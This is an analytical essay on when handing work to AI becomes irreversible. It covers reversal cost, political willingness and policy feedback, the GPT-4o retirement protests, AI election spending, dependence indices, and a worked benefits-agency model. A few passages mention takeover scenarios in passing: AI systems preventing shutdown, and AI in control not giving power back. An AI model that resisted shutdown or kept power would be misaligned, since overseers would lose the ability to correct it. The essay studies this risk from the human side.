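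*Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user until the end of October. A price that low could lead an agency to hand a function to AI. If the price later rises, the function could still stay with AI, an effect called hysteresis.

The second loss was more abrupt. On 12 June, a US export control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access.

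Its other models kept working throughout, so customers could carry on with a less capable one without switching suppliers. It is unclear whether any customer gave work back to people during the interruption, but 18 days would have been too short to recruit and train many of them.

These events suggest that organisations will usually try another AI system before they try people, which makes hysteresis stronger. In the agency's case, a system that costs an extra $70 million a year would justify a reversal. But if a rival supplier's system costs only $20 million extra and is cheap to install, the agency will switch to that system instead. The total cost of using AI crosses the reversal threshold only if every acceptable supplier becomes too expensive or unreliable, or if a law rules them all out.

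### Too expensive for whom?

The cost of a reversal can mark a point of no return only when compared with the most that decision-makers would pay. A bill of $400 million might bankrupt a small insurer, while a national government could pay it if voters cared enough. The same government might refuse to spend $40 million to take back a function that few people notice.

The calculation also depends on the cost of capital. Without uncertainty, lowering it from 10% to 5% halves the extra annual cost of AI above which the agency should take its function back, from $40 million to $20 million. A public agency that can borrow cheaply may therefore find a reversal worthwhile when a private company with the same staff, software and contract would not.

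The cost can also depend on the deadline. The insurer might need £16 million to make the change in a year but £30 million to do it in three months, because it would have to hire expensive temporary staff and outbid other employers. It may be impossible to make the change in one week, because extra money can't produce trained handlers that quickly.

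## Who would resist taking a function back: political willingness

A reversal costs too much when its cost exceeds *political willingness*, the highest reversal cost that the people with power to decide would accept and keep paying. The cost of taking back the government agency's benefit decisions rises as its staff and offices disappear, and willingness may fall as more people come to prefer things as they are.

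### How a policy creates its own defenders

Political scientists call this second process *policy feedback*. They traditionally studied how politics produces policies, and later began to study how policies change politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993), a review of four books on the subject, argues that feedback works through two main mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives to act politically, and they provide information and cues that encourage people to interpret events in a particular way.

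Once a government starts paying a state pension, for example, people save less and retire earlier because they expect the money. They share an interest in keeping the pension, and an organisation can recruit them to defend it. A politician who proposes a cut faces millions of people who know what they would lose, while each taxpayer would save too little to campaign for the cut. Repealing the pension is therefore much harder than blocking it would have been.

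Andrea Campbell traced these steps for Social Security, the American state pension, in her book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). As benefits grew, older Americans became the country's most politically active age group, because they had more money, more free time and a strong reason to vote. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early. Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against penalising them unfairly.

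Pierson's *“Policy Feedbacks” and Political Change* compares pension reform under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Thatcher's government had more success, making deep cuts to Britain's state earnings-related pension in 1986. The scheme had started only in 1978, so few people had built up large entitlements, and many employees had a pension from their employer instead. A handover to AI may likewise be easier to undo politically while it is new.

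### Who would defend an automated function?

Suppose the agency's AI system saves $12 million a year. The supplier knows exactly how much income it would lose if the agency took the function back, and it probably already employs lobbyists.

Spending the savings creates other defenders of the automation. If the legislature uses the $12 million to employ 150 school nurses, a reversal means finding new money or dismissing the nurses. The nurses' union and the pupils' parents then have a reason to oppose the reversal, even if they don't care who decides benefit claims. After a few years, hardly anyone remembers that the money came from automation.

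Applicants who once waited six weeks now get a decision within a day, and most would dislike going back. People the system wrongly refuses would gain from taking the function back, but they are scattered and may not know the system made a mistake.

The agency's former caseworkers ought to be the strongest advocates for taking the function back. On the day of the handover they share a workplace and a union, which is how staff at Commonwealth Bank got their job cuts withdrawn within weeks. Five years later they have other jobs and belong to other unions or none. People who would have become caseworkers never find out that they lost anything. The demand for reversal is therefore strongest at the start, before anyone knows how well the AI system will work.

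A new California law may make displaced workers easier to find. From January 2027, employers that must give notice of a mass layoff will have to say whether automation is a substantial cause, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The notice must list the affected occupations and the job functions being automated, and the state will publish summaries. But a company that stops replacing people who leave, as Klarna has, may never have to file a notice.

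### When a policy loses its support

Policies can also turn people against them, as Patashnik writes in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, citing work by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, among others, on policies that fail to reinforce themselves.

Older Americans, who had defended Social Security effectively, used the same political strength to get rid of a new benefit. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to cover very large medical bills, and charged them for it. Many of the better-off already had similar cover from a former employer and objected to paying extra tax. Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

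Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms after they become law. The 1986 tax reform closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but it left in place the committees that grant tax breaks and the lobbyists who ask for them. Later Congresses raised rates and added new tax breaks. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their networks to use their new freedom.

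Support can collapse when an organised group suffers losses that nobody foresaw, when politicians win votes by drawing attention to people's losses, or when a better alternative appears. For the agency, a doctors' association might find that the AI system keeps refusing seriously ill patients, and an opposition party could then campaign on those cases. New software might let a caseworker decide twice as many claims, which would make a reversal cheaper. *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining* (Daugbjerg and Bazzan) examines how such feedback can lead a government to abandon a policy instrument altogether.

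From 2016 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to estimate how much it had overpaid welfare recipients. It sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money that many of them did not owe. Critics objected within months, but the government kept relying on the method until late 2019, when its legal defence was failing. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows that people with little money or organisation can help to defeat an automated system, although it took them about three years and the help of lawyers.

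A policy may produce support and backlash at the same time. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, Jacobs and Mettler stress that policies don't always change later politics, and that the changes take different forms. The law, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, helped its opponents win the next congressional election. Seven years later, those opponents controlled Congress and the presidency but failed to repeal it, partly because so many people would have lost their insurance.

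A handover to AI becomes entrenched if the benefits come early, the people who receive them can organise and have planned around them, and the old department has closed. Backlash is more likely if the harm falls on an organised group that can trace it to the AI system, and if people can see an affordable alternative. The outcome may therefore depend more on who loses, and how soon they find out, than on how many people gain.

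### The users who won back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default AI model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical purposes, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Lai concludes that removing people's choice of model helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights, although the data can show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, so a small group can win a concession, at least when it is easy to grant. In this case, OpenAI only had to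 make an existing model available again.

The second attempt to keep GPT-4o failed. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT about two weeks later. The #keep4o movement, by then described in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) as a global coalition of users and developers, launched a campaign against the decision. OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

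That percentage probably understates how many people wanted the model, because The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Users posted more then than when they had succeeded in getting the model back, so the volume of protest is a poor measure of political strength.

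This dispute was about replacing one AI system with another, so it is only indirect evidence about reversal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that emotional attachment may keep some systems in use longer than is technically best. Few people are likely to become attached to a system that decides benefit claims, so dependence in daily work is the closer parallel. That dependence could be stronger when the alternative is a slower human service. Among the posts Wu studied that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement.

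### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors in AI have organised on a much larger scale. In the 2026 US congressional elections, two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, campaigned over how strictly to regulate AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) gives the amounts they had raised before the election:

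| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI regulation | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, venture capitalists | Anthropic and its chief executive |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners, with two races undecided | 41 | 10 |

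Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks. Just before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, where Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written a state law regulating AI.

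Leading the Future also lost support over the Bores race. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees objected. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. In South Carolina, a normally safe state, a Republican senator lost despite support from AI money. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in these elections and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, so AI was only one of several possible causes.

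Public opinion was moving against the industry. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republican incumbents after campaigning on unease about data centres.

Both networks promote AI and disagree about how to regulate it, which is a different question from whether people should take any function back. Their spending shows that AI suppliers can organise quickly to defend their interests, but don't all want the same laws. Defending an existing handover should be easier than winning an election. Most US federal legislation needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so a supplier may need to persuade only 41 senators to block a law requiring a reversal.

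### California's law on automated firing

California shows that political support can change quickly and that gaining it may require compromise. In September 2025 its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human review of AI decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. A union federation supported the bill and a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

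On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a new version of the 2025 bill. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The new law leaves out independent contractors and most other employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion, which the 2025 bill had covered. Newsom may not have become more willing to impose costs on employers, since the new law requires less of them.

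The law keeps some people involved and gives unions a rule to enforce, but it does not require a reversal. A manager who corroborates a machine's recommendations may lose the ability to judge a case from scratch, like the clerk who approves the insurer's automated decisions. Errors in the function the law covers harm employees, many of whom already have unions to speak for them. Benefit applicants would find it harder to win a similar law.

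### What could measure political willingness?

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) defines political will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. The definition has four parts: enough decision makers must be in support, they must agree on what the problem is and have it on their formal agenda, their support must be committed, and they must agree on a solution that could work.

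To apply this to the agency, an analyst would first list everyone who could block a reversal, such as the finance minister and the legislature's budget committee. The analyst would then check whether these people describe the problem the same way, what they stand to lose, and whether anyone has set aside money for a plan. This is better than saying that a government "lacks political will" whenever it does nothing.

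The result is a description, so it can't be compared directly with the agency's $400 million reversal cost. Post and colleagues also include the capacity to carry out a policy in political will. If the agency had no trained caseworkers left, it would therefore score badly even if every minister wanted a reversal, and criteria that also counted practitioners would count the same shortage twice. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, recommends treating inaction as a collective action problem instead. For example, five ministers might all want the reversal while each waits for another to pay for it.

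Surveys can measure willingness in money by asking people how much extra tax they would pay. The agency's reversal would cost the equivalent of $40 million a year, or $4 for each of 10 million taxpayers. Suppose a survey finds that taxpayers would pay an average of $6. A referendum on a $4 tax could still lose heavily, because the average could come from one taxpayer in ten who would pay $60 and nine who would pay nothing. If that tenth were well organised, though, they might persuade the legislature to act anyway. Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014), in *Defining Public Will*, warn against equating public will with majority opinion, because a society contains many publics.

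People also find such questions hard to answer consistently. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A survey about the agency might similarly measure how people feel about machines judging the poor, regardless of what the reversal would cost or achieve.

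The advantage of budget votes is that legislators are committing real money. But the votes don't cover proposals that never reach the floor, and a vote for a large budget bill may not show what a legislator thinks of any one item. A single vote also covers only a short period. Congress, for example, asked for faster nuclear test readiness but never fully funded it. The agency would need to know whether legislators would pay its caseworkers in the fifth year as well as the first.

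Lobbying and campaign totals measure effort by organised groups. They miss people who have no lobby, such as former caseworkers, and can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The purpose of the money may also be unclear. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 advertising campaigns and describes one ad praising a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another praising a Republican as a warrior for it. A legislator may also give in to the threat of a large campaign, and the totals won't record that campaign if it never runs.

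The most direct evidence of political willingness is what governments have paid for past reversals, but close comparisons are rare. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government took over airport security screening from private contractors and hired more than 55,000 screeners in about a year. One contract for recruiting and assessing them grew from $104 million to about $741 million. But people had done the screening all along, so the work moved from one employer to another. The amount is also only a minimum estimate of what Congress would have paid, because it might have accepted a larger bill. Where governments found a reversal too expensive, there is no spending to measure. Robodebt's A$721 million was a refund of money that the government had no right to keep, so it does not measure how much ministers would pay to restore human judgement.

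### Can something that rises and falls mark a point of no return?

Some writers on AI risk distinguish a "hard" point of no return, after which AI systems could prevent people from switching them off, from a "soft" one, after which people no longer want to. The obvious objection to the soft version is that people can change their minds. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a narrower one within a year. Before September 2001 there was little prospect of a federal airport screening workforce, but a month after the attacks the Senate voted 100 to 0 to create one. Political willingness that is too low today may be high enough after the next scandal.

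This objection is right about willingness on its own, except in the kind of society that Kulveit and his co-authors fear, where AI has weakened voters and institutions so much that no independent group could ever change course. Showing that a society has reached that state would take far more evidence than low support for one reversal.

It is better to estimate how likely a coalition able to reverse the handover is to form before the handover meets one of the other criteria. Public anger in year six won't help if the last person who could train caseworkers retired in year five. When the Senate changed its mind in 2001, it could act because thousands of airport screeners were already at work and new ones needed only a few weeks of training.

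The coalition also has to last until people have taken the function back. Suppose such coalitions form at an average rate of *a* a year and collapse at a rate of *b*. If T is the number of years left in which to begin a reversal and R is the rebuilding time, the chance of success is roughly

*(1 − e^(−aT)) × e^(−bR)*

The first factor is the chance that a coalition forms in time, and the second is the chance that it survives the rebuilding. If one forms every ten years on average and lasts four, then *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.25, which gives:

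| Years left to begin | Rebuilding takes 1 year | Rebuilding takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 31% | 14% |
| 10 | 49% | 23% |

The formula assumes that no second coalition forms after the first collapses. It also treats *a* as constant, although a scandal could raise it overnight and a growing reversal cost would gradually lower it. A researcher could estimate *a* by following many automated functions for years and counting the serious, funded attempts to take them back, but so far there are few attempts to count. This uncertainty greatly affects the result. With two years left and a one-year rebuild, the chance is 3% if *a* is 0.02 and 49% if it is 0.5.

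On this approach, the agency could define its point of no return as the moment when the chance of a successful reversal falls below, say, 5%. The 5% threshold is a convention, and nobody could measure the chance precisely enough to say in which month it fell below that level. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single figure. Keeping enough caseworkers in practice to extend the time left from two years to ten would more than triple the chance of success, even if the politics stayed the same.

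## Which criteria can be measured, and how they disagree

Two careful people who apply different criteria to the same handover can disagree about whether it is still reversible, because the criteria depend on quantities that differ in how fast they change and how they are measured. A legislature can change its mind in a month, while an insurer may take decades to lose its last claims handler. Some of these quantities are logged every day, and others can only be estimated.

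The table lists reversal cost and political willingness separately because different people hold the figures. An "optimistic" error makes reversal look easier than it is, and a "pessimistic" one makes it look harder. The last column shows when the measurement changes relative to when reversal becomes infeasible.

| Criterion | What people observe | Who holds the data | Possible updates | Usual error | Ease of gaming | When it changes |
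|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding takes longer than the tolerable disruption | Timed drills, past restarts, estimates of harm | The organisation, sometimes its regulator | Yearly | Optimistic | Easy on paper, hard in a surprise drill | Before |
| Too few practitioners | Who passes a test without AI | Employers, professional bodies | Twice a year | Optimistic | Easy with job titles, hard with tests | Falls before, but usually reaches zero long after |
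| Volume ratio above 1 | Cases, minutes per case, people available | Whoever runs the AI system | Daily for cases, yearly for the rest | Pessimistic | Easy, by choosing the baseline | Before or after, depending on the deadline |
| Reversal cost too high | Quotations, payroll, estimates | The organisation and its suppliers | Yearly | Optimistic | Easy | Before, if someone prices it |
| Political willingness too low | Votes, budgets, surveys | Mostly public | At each budget or survey | Either way | Fairly easy | Before or after |

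### Reasons for the ratings

Estimates of rebuilding time are usually too short, as the US Army's forecasts for artillery shells were, though one missile line beat its schedule.

Rebuilding time is also easy to game, because a firm can write down a recovery target that nobody has tried to meet. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the process or stopped maintaining it, even if the firm still lists it in its register. A surprise drill with the AI system switched off is much harder to fake, and yearly drills would show rebuilding time growing as people leave.

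The tolerable disruption can also overstate how long a firm has to rebuild, because an AI system can become less accurate without stopping. Shelby describes a credit model that still scores every application on time but makes worse decisions after the firm starts lending to a new kind of customer. A monitor that looks for outages would miss this. If customers can bear three months of bad decisions and the firm takes two months to notice them, it has only one month left to rebuild.

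Counting practitioners by job title overstates how many people can still do the work. The accountants, for example, kept their posts for a decade but forgot how to do routine tasks. Testing people without AI corrects this, although an employer could still send only its best people. Two tests a year seem reasonable, since newly trained people lose half their gains in accuracy in about six and a half months.

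Case numbers are the easiest figures to update. The volume ratio usually makes taking the function back look harder than it is, because much of the volume exists only because AI lowered its cost. An organisation can also manipulate the ratio without falsifying anything. For example, the imaginary insurer's ratio was 8 or 0.16, depending on which claims it counted.

Outsiders can check very little of a reversal cost, because even the organisation has to guess parts of it. Estimates based on the known cases will tend to be too low, since most of those cases were early reversals of jobs that people learn quickly. A manager can also adjust the guesses to suit the decision.

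Political willingness is the hardest of the five criteria to measure. A measurement can soon be out of date, as with California's bills on automated firing. Surveys can overstate or understate it, and a well-funded campaign can shift their results.

### What indices of AI dependence measure

Researchers have proposed several indices of dependence on AI, which organisations could use instead of inventing their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a definition of permanent disempowerment that is useful for judging them. It requires both the loss of meaningful human influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. An index that tracks only how much AI does could detect the loss of influence, but not whether people could still reverse it.

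Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic, cultural and political indicators. For the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include the share of popular content that people still create. Their political indicators include AI's role in legal processes and security services, the complexity of laws (as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them), and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

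Most of these indicators track AI's share of an activity. If AI systems made every major decision at a company, the indicator would be 100% whether the managers who used to make them still worked there or had retired ten years ago. Two of the political indicators come closer to measuring reversibility. People would struggle to resume drafting laws they can't understand, and voters can't force a reversal if elections no longer affect what governments do. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and neither indicator specifies a deadline for taking the function back or the level of service people would have to provide.

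Another approach is to estimate how much work people could hand over to AI. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks on a four-level scale, from tasks where an AI agent has no useful role to tasks where a person only assigns the work and accepts the result. After weighting the tasks by employment in 146 countries, the paper estimates that people could delegate 35.2% of task time at least partly, but only 2.5% fully. The models also recorded obstacles to delegation, such as a law that requires a licensed person to sign.

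This index describes what the technology allows, whether or not any employer has used it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compare it with eight other measures, including Frey and Osborne's (2017) estimate of the probability that computers could take over an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues' (2024) assessment of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and Anthropic's Economic Index, which records the tasks people bring to Claude. None of the nine, including the new index, measures whether people could resume a task after handing it over. The new index could still help in choosing which tasks to examine first, since a task that AI can do fully and that people need years to learn deserves more attention than one a newcomer can learn in a week.

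Some measures apply to a single AI system. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) defines an Autonomy Index, the average of four scores for how independently a system decides, acts, adapts and modifies itself. The score for deciding is the share of operational decisions the system carries out without a person overriding it.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a Dependency Ratio, which divides the quality of the AI system's work alone by the quality of the work people and AI do together. If the system gets 80% of cases right alone and 84% with caseworkers, the ratio is 0.95, which the paper classes as AI-dominated. The ratio leaves out how well the caseworkers do alone, so it could be 0.95 whether they get 82% of cases right without the system or only 30%.

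Park and colleagues base their threshold on the ratio of AI to expert test scores, which has a similar gap. The ratio can't rise above 1, so once the system matches the experts, the ratio stays at 1 even if the experts then lose their skill.

Measures of use can also make it look as if an organisation has recovered when it has not. If an organisation switched off its AI system, its Autonomy Index would fall to zero that day, but removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, as *AI Debris* (2026) points out. Output figures can also hide a loss of capacity. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), firms that replace people may keep up their output while losing the ability to recover, and often discover this only when something breaks.

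In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux look instead at who has the power to decide. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study *decisive coalitions*, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. They measure how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest are, and whether people or AI systems belong to them. For example, if a caseworker and a supervisor once had to agree on each benefit claim and an AI system can now decide alone, the smallest coalition has shrunk from two people to one AI system. The measure would show if the supervisor regained the power to decide, but not whether the supervisor still knew how to assess a claim.

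In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. A falling override rate is hard to interpret, because people may have stopped checking or the system may have improved. He gives three reasons a loss of agency could become irreversible: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing the systems might cost too much. The last two correspond to criteria in the table.

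Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess their "reversibility capacity", meaning whether they could restore human decision-making. This is the right quantity to assess, but the recommendation does not yet include a way to measure it. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decisions.

### Registers and tests that come closer

Financial regulators hold the closest thing to official data on reversal. The European Union's DORA rules require financial firms to keep a register of their outside computer services. For each service that supports a critical function, a firm must state how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan, and whether taking the service back in-house (the "possibility of reintegration") would be easy, difficult or highly complex. The register therefore records the difficulty of switching suppliers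 separately from that of bringing the service in-house, which is closer to a reversal.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has collected their outsourcing registers every year since 2022, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024). In a later analysis, the ECB reports that 82% of the critical functions that banks outsource to external companies would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so both problems apply to about 78% of the critical functions outsourced to external companies.

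These figures cover all outsourcing, not just AI, and a bank that takes a service back may run it on its own computers without employing any clerks. Firms also assess themselves. On the EU's form, they give the date of the supplier's last audit, but not the date they last tried to do the work themselves. A firm that would need six months to take the work back and one that would need six years could both choose "highly complex".

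Monitoring of AI itself is less developed. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most of these authorities let firms choose whether to provide data, collection is usually ad hoc, and definitions of AI differ. The board suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services to measure how easily one could be replaced. This comparison would help a bank find another AI supplier, but it wouldn't help the bank find people to do the work.

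*When Not to Automate* (2026) gives each role a recovery score, which is higher for roles that would be harder to restore. Half the score depends on whether a manual backup process exists, and the other half on how many hours of downtime the organisation can tolerate, up to 48. A role with no backup that can stop for only one hour scores about 0.84. The score leaves out rebuilding time, so a benefits office that can stop for three months and has an old procedures manual could score 0.15, the lowest possible, even if training new staff would take three years.

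Shelby's classification of AI systems includes a time limit, the firm's impact tolerance. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or supplier, *degradable* if the firm could fall back on a manual process or simple software within that limit, and *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback. A firm with a well-staffed contact centre could cope without its customer service chatbot, but if it cuts the centre's staff, the chatbot moves towards "irreducible" without any change in the software. The classification has only three levels, and Shelby leaves a numerical score for future work.

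The most direct way to measure whether a handover can be reversed is to take the AI away for a while. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes doing this to see whether work continues safely, and recording how long people take to detect a problem and recover from it. If output with AI rises while unaided performance falls, the organisation is losing its fallback. The test covers only the staff who take part, in one workplace at a time, and none of the indices above includes the results.

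### How four criteria judge the same agency

A hypothetical benefits agency, different from the one in the earlier cost calculations, has 2,000 caseworkers who decide 4 million claims a year. Each claim takes 48 minutes and each caseworker spends 1,600 hours a year on claims, so the work exactly fills their time. The agency hands the decisions to an AI system and dismisses 1,800 caseworkers. The other 200 decide appeals without AI so that they stay in practice, and the agency replaces any of them who leave.

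Applying becomes easier, and the number of claims grows by 15% a year. After ten years the agency receives about 16.2 million claims, which would take about 8,090 caseworkers. Each practitioner can train four recruits in an 18-month round, after which the recruits can teach as well. The rebuilding times, counted in whole rounds, are:

| Practitioners left | Old volume (2,000 people) | Volume after ten years (8,090 people) |
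|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 4.5 years | 6 years |

These times may be underestimates. If only the original 200 people can teach, they train 800 per round, and reaching 8,090 takes 15 years instead of 4.5.

Suppose claimants can bear three months without decisions. Even one training round takes 18 months, so after a sudden failure the agency depends on the people it dismissed. To keep the queue below three months' worth of claims during that round, people would have to handle 83% of the old volume from the start. That takes 1,667 caseworkers, so 1,467 of the 1,800 dismissed would have to return at once.

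If the number of former caseworkers who are willing to return and can still do the work halves every year, it falls below 1,467 after about three and a half months. Under the time criterion, the agency passes its point of no return then. Reducing the minimum service would help only if it were set very low, because the 200 remaining caseworkers can decide only 10% of the old volume.

The cost criterion leads to the same conclusion, but later. At $80,000 per caseworker, wages for human decisions would total $160 million a year at the old volume and about $647 million a year after ten years. If recruits earn full pay while they train, training adds a one-off $216 million at the old volume or $947 million after ten years. If the legislature would pay no more than $300 million a year in wages, the wage bill would pass that limit after about four and a half years.

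For the volume criterion, suppose the agency allows itself three years to rebuild. In that time it can train enough people to grow its staff from 200 to 5,000. After about six and a half years, handling the claims will take more than 5,000 people. If claims continue to grow during the training, the agency has to start rebuilding three years before then.

| Criterion | Chosen limit | When the agency passes it |
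|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding time | Three months without decisions | After 3.5 months |
| Reversal cost | $300 million a year in wages | After 4.5 years |
| Volume ratio | More people than it can train in three years | After 6.5 years |
| No practitioners | Nobody left | Never, while it replaces leavers |

If the agency stopped replacing its 200 caseworkers and half of them left every five years, the last would go after about 38 years.

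The verdicts differ partly because the criteria apply to different situations. The three-month limit matters when the AI system fails suddenly. If the legislature decided in the second year that people must take over in the fifth, the AI system could keep working while they trained. The agency would need about 4,020 caseworkers by the fifth year, which it could manage. The agency would therefore have passed the point of no return for a forced reversal but not for a planned one.

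### Why the criteria disagree

The criteria are also linked, so they don't provide independent evidence. The number of practitioners and the volume of work together determine how many training rounds the agency needs, and therefore how long rebuilding takes. They also determine how many people it has to recruit and pay, and therefore most of the cost. Political willingness matters only in comparison with that cost.

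The link between volume and time is especially close. For the agency with 200 practitioners, the volume ratio depends on the deadline like this:

| Deadline | People ready | Ratio at the old volume | Ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 18 months | 1,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 years | 5,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 years | 25,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The ratio drops below 1 at the three-year deadline at the old volume, and at 4.5 years after ten years of growth, matching the rebuilding times. A volume ratio with a three-month deadline is therefore equivalent to the time criterion, unless people's speed is the obstacle.

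An index that averaged the criteria would count the same loss several times. When the agency dismisses caseworkers, its practitioner count falls, and its rebuilding time, volume ratio and reversal cost all rise. Rehiring the same people would improve all four measures.

"No practitioners left" is the easiest criterion to state and to write into law, but for this agency it would give the latest warning. The agency fails the time criterion once it can call on fewer than 1,667 of its original 2,000 caseworkers, a loss of about 17%, while "no practitioners left" would not apply until it had lost them all. A rule that required at least one practitioner would permit a rebuilding time of seven and a half years, even at the old volume.

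The order can differ for other functions. Bulk payments can hardly be delayed and failed the time criterion long before AI, so that criterion is of little use in judging a new handover of them. By contrast, a country can go years without designing a new submarine. If it employs only a few designers, who would need many years to train successors, the last one's retirement may make the loss irreversible. The number of practitioners is then the more useful measure, provided someone acts before it reaches zero.

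## From measurement to warning threshold

An organisation needs time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out, so an alarm raised at the point of no return comes too late. A *warning threshold* is a measured value, set before that point, at which an agreed response begins. The gap between the two has to allow for how much the measured value will worsen before the response has been carried out.

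### Setting the alarm

Suppose the insurer's AI supplier has promised 24 months' notice before it withdraws the claims system, so the longest rebuilding time the insurer can accept is 24 months. Each year more former handlers leave or forget the work, which adds three months to the rebuilding time. If the insurer needs two years to notice and act, the rebuilding time grows by six months before the response takes effect. The insurer therefore has to raise the alarm when rebuilding would take 18 months.

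In general, if L is the longest acceptable rebuilding time, *g* is its growth per year and *d* is the delay in years, then

*alarm value = L − g × d*

Ordinary delays can add up to two years. An insurer that tests its handlers every six months can notice a problem six months late. Analysing the results might take another two months, and getting the board's approval four more. Another year might pass before enough handlers have retrained to stop rebuilding time from growing.

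With a limit of 24 months, the alarm values are:

| Growth in rebuilding time | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month a year | 23 months | 22 months | 20 months |
| 3 months a year | 21 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 6 months a year | 18 months | 12 months | 0 |
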